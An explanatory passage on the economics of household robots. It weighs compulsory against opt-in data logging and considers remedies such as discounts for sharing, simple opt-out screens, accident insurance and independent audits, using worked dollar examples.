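Compulsory logging earns the manufacturer nearly three times as much as the opt-in scheme, even though 3,000 families would rather have no logging. All three groups of families do better under the opt-in scheme, and so does everyone taken together, but the manufacturer would need a reason to give up $130,000 a month.

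Losing customers could be that reason. If compulsory logging made the 1,000 very private families cancel, the opt-in scheme would be more profitable as long as each of their subscriptions earned the manufacturer more than $110 a month. Families that bought the robot outright would have no subscription to cancel.

Voluntary sharing encourages free riding, because one family's recordings make up only one ten-thousandth of the data. Even a relaxed family, which would lose just $5 of privacy by sharing, can refuse and still get nearly all the improvement. If every family reasons this way, nobody gets the improvement. Some people will share out of goodwill, but the manufacturer shouldn't assume that those who refuse see no value in a better robot.

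### What the remedies would change

**A discount for sharing** solves this problem by paying families for something that benefits everyone else. In the example, the discounts cost the manufacturer $70,000 a month, and it loses another $60,000 in net value from the 3,000 homes that don't share. If those homes are typical, the company also loses recordings from about 15 of the 50 stiff racks. It may have to recruit some of these families as paid volunteers.

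The company could recover part of the cost by raising everyone's price by $10 before offering the discount. Families that refuse to share would then pay $10 more for their privacy. They would still be better off than under compulsory logging, but the relaxed families would be $2 a month worse off. Customers need to know what the robot cost before the increase to judge whether the discount is real.

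A family that refuses to share its robot's data should get the same policy releases, safety fixes and household memory as everyone else, so that the manufacturer can't make sharing compulsory in practice. This makes refusing more attractive, so the manufacturer will collect less data unless it also offers a discount for sharing. It may also have to put a more powerful computer in the robot or run some tasks on its servers without keeping the images.

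The choice also has to be easy to make. *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), a report by the American privacy group EPIC, lists common obstacles to opting out, such as preselected boxes, confusing wording, and having to log in or pay for a subscription first. A robot's setup screen could ask one question with two equally visible answers. This would cost almost nothing to build, but the company might collect much less data.

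**Insurance** shows the manufacturer the expected cost of accidents before they happen. In the earlier example, an insurer would have to charge at least $146 per robot a year if every robot explored daily. If only the 50 robots with stiff racks practised, with at most 30 attempts each, expected claims would be about $30 a year for the whole fleet. The lower premium would give the manufacturer a reason to limit practice, provided the insurer can check what the robots do. Insurance can also pay an injured person if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

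The manufacturer has to pay a premium, which will probably be high at first because insurers have little accident data. An insured manufacturer may also become less careful, so the policy should leave it responsible for part of each claim. The EU directive doesn't require such insurance, but the European Commission must cover the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the law by December 2030.

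**An independent audit** lets customers and insurers check the manufacturer's promises, though it doesn't change the payoffs directly. An auditor could run several robots with data sharing switched off and measure what they send. Encrypted traffic shows how much data leaves the home but not whether the company keeps it, so the auditor would also need access to the company's servers. The auditor could also check the release tests and the limits on practice.

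A hypothetical audit costing $300,000 a year would add $30 a year per robot in a fleet of 10,000 but $300 in a fleet of 1,000, so small manufacturers would find it much harder to afford. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. It would be better for the insurer to choose, because the insurer has to pay if the auditor misses a dangerous fault.
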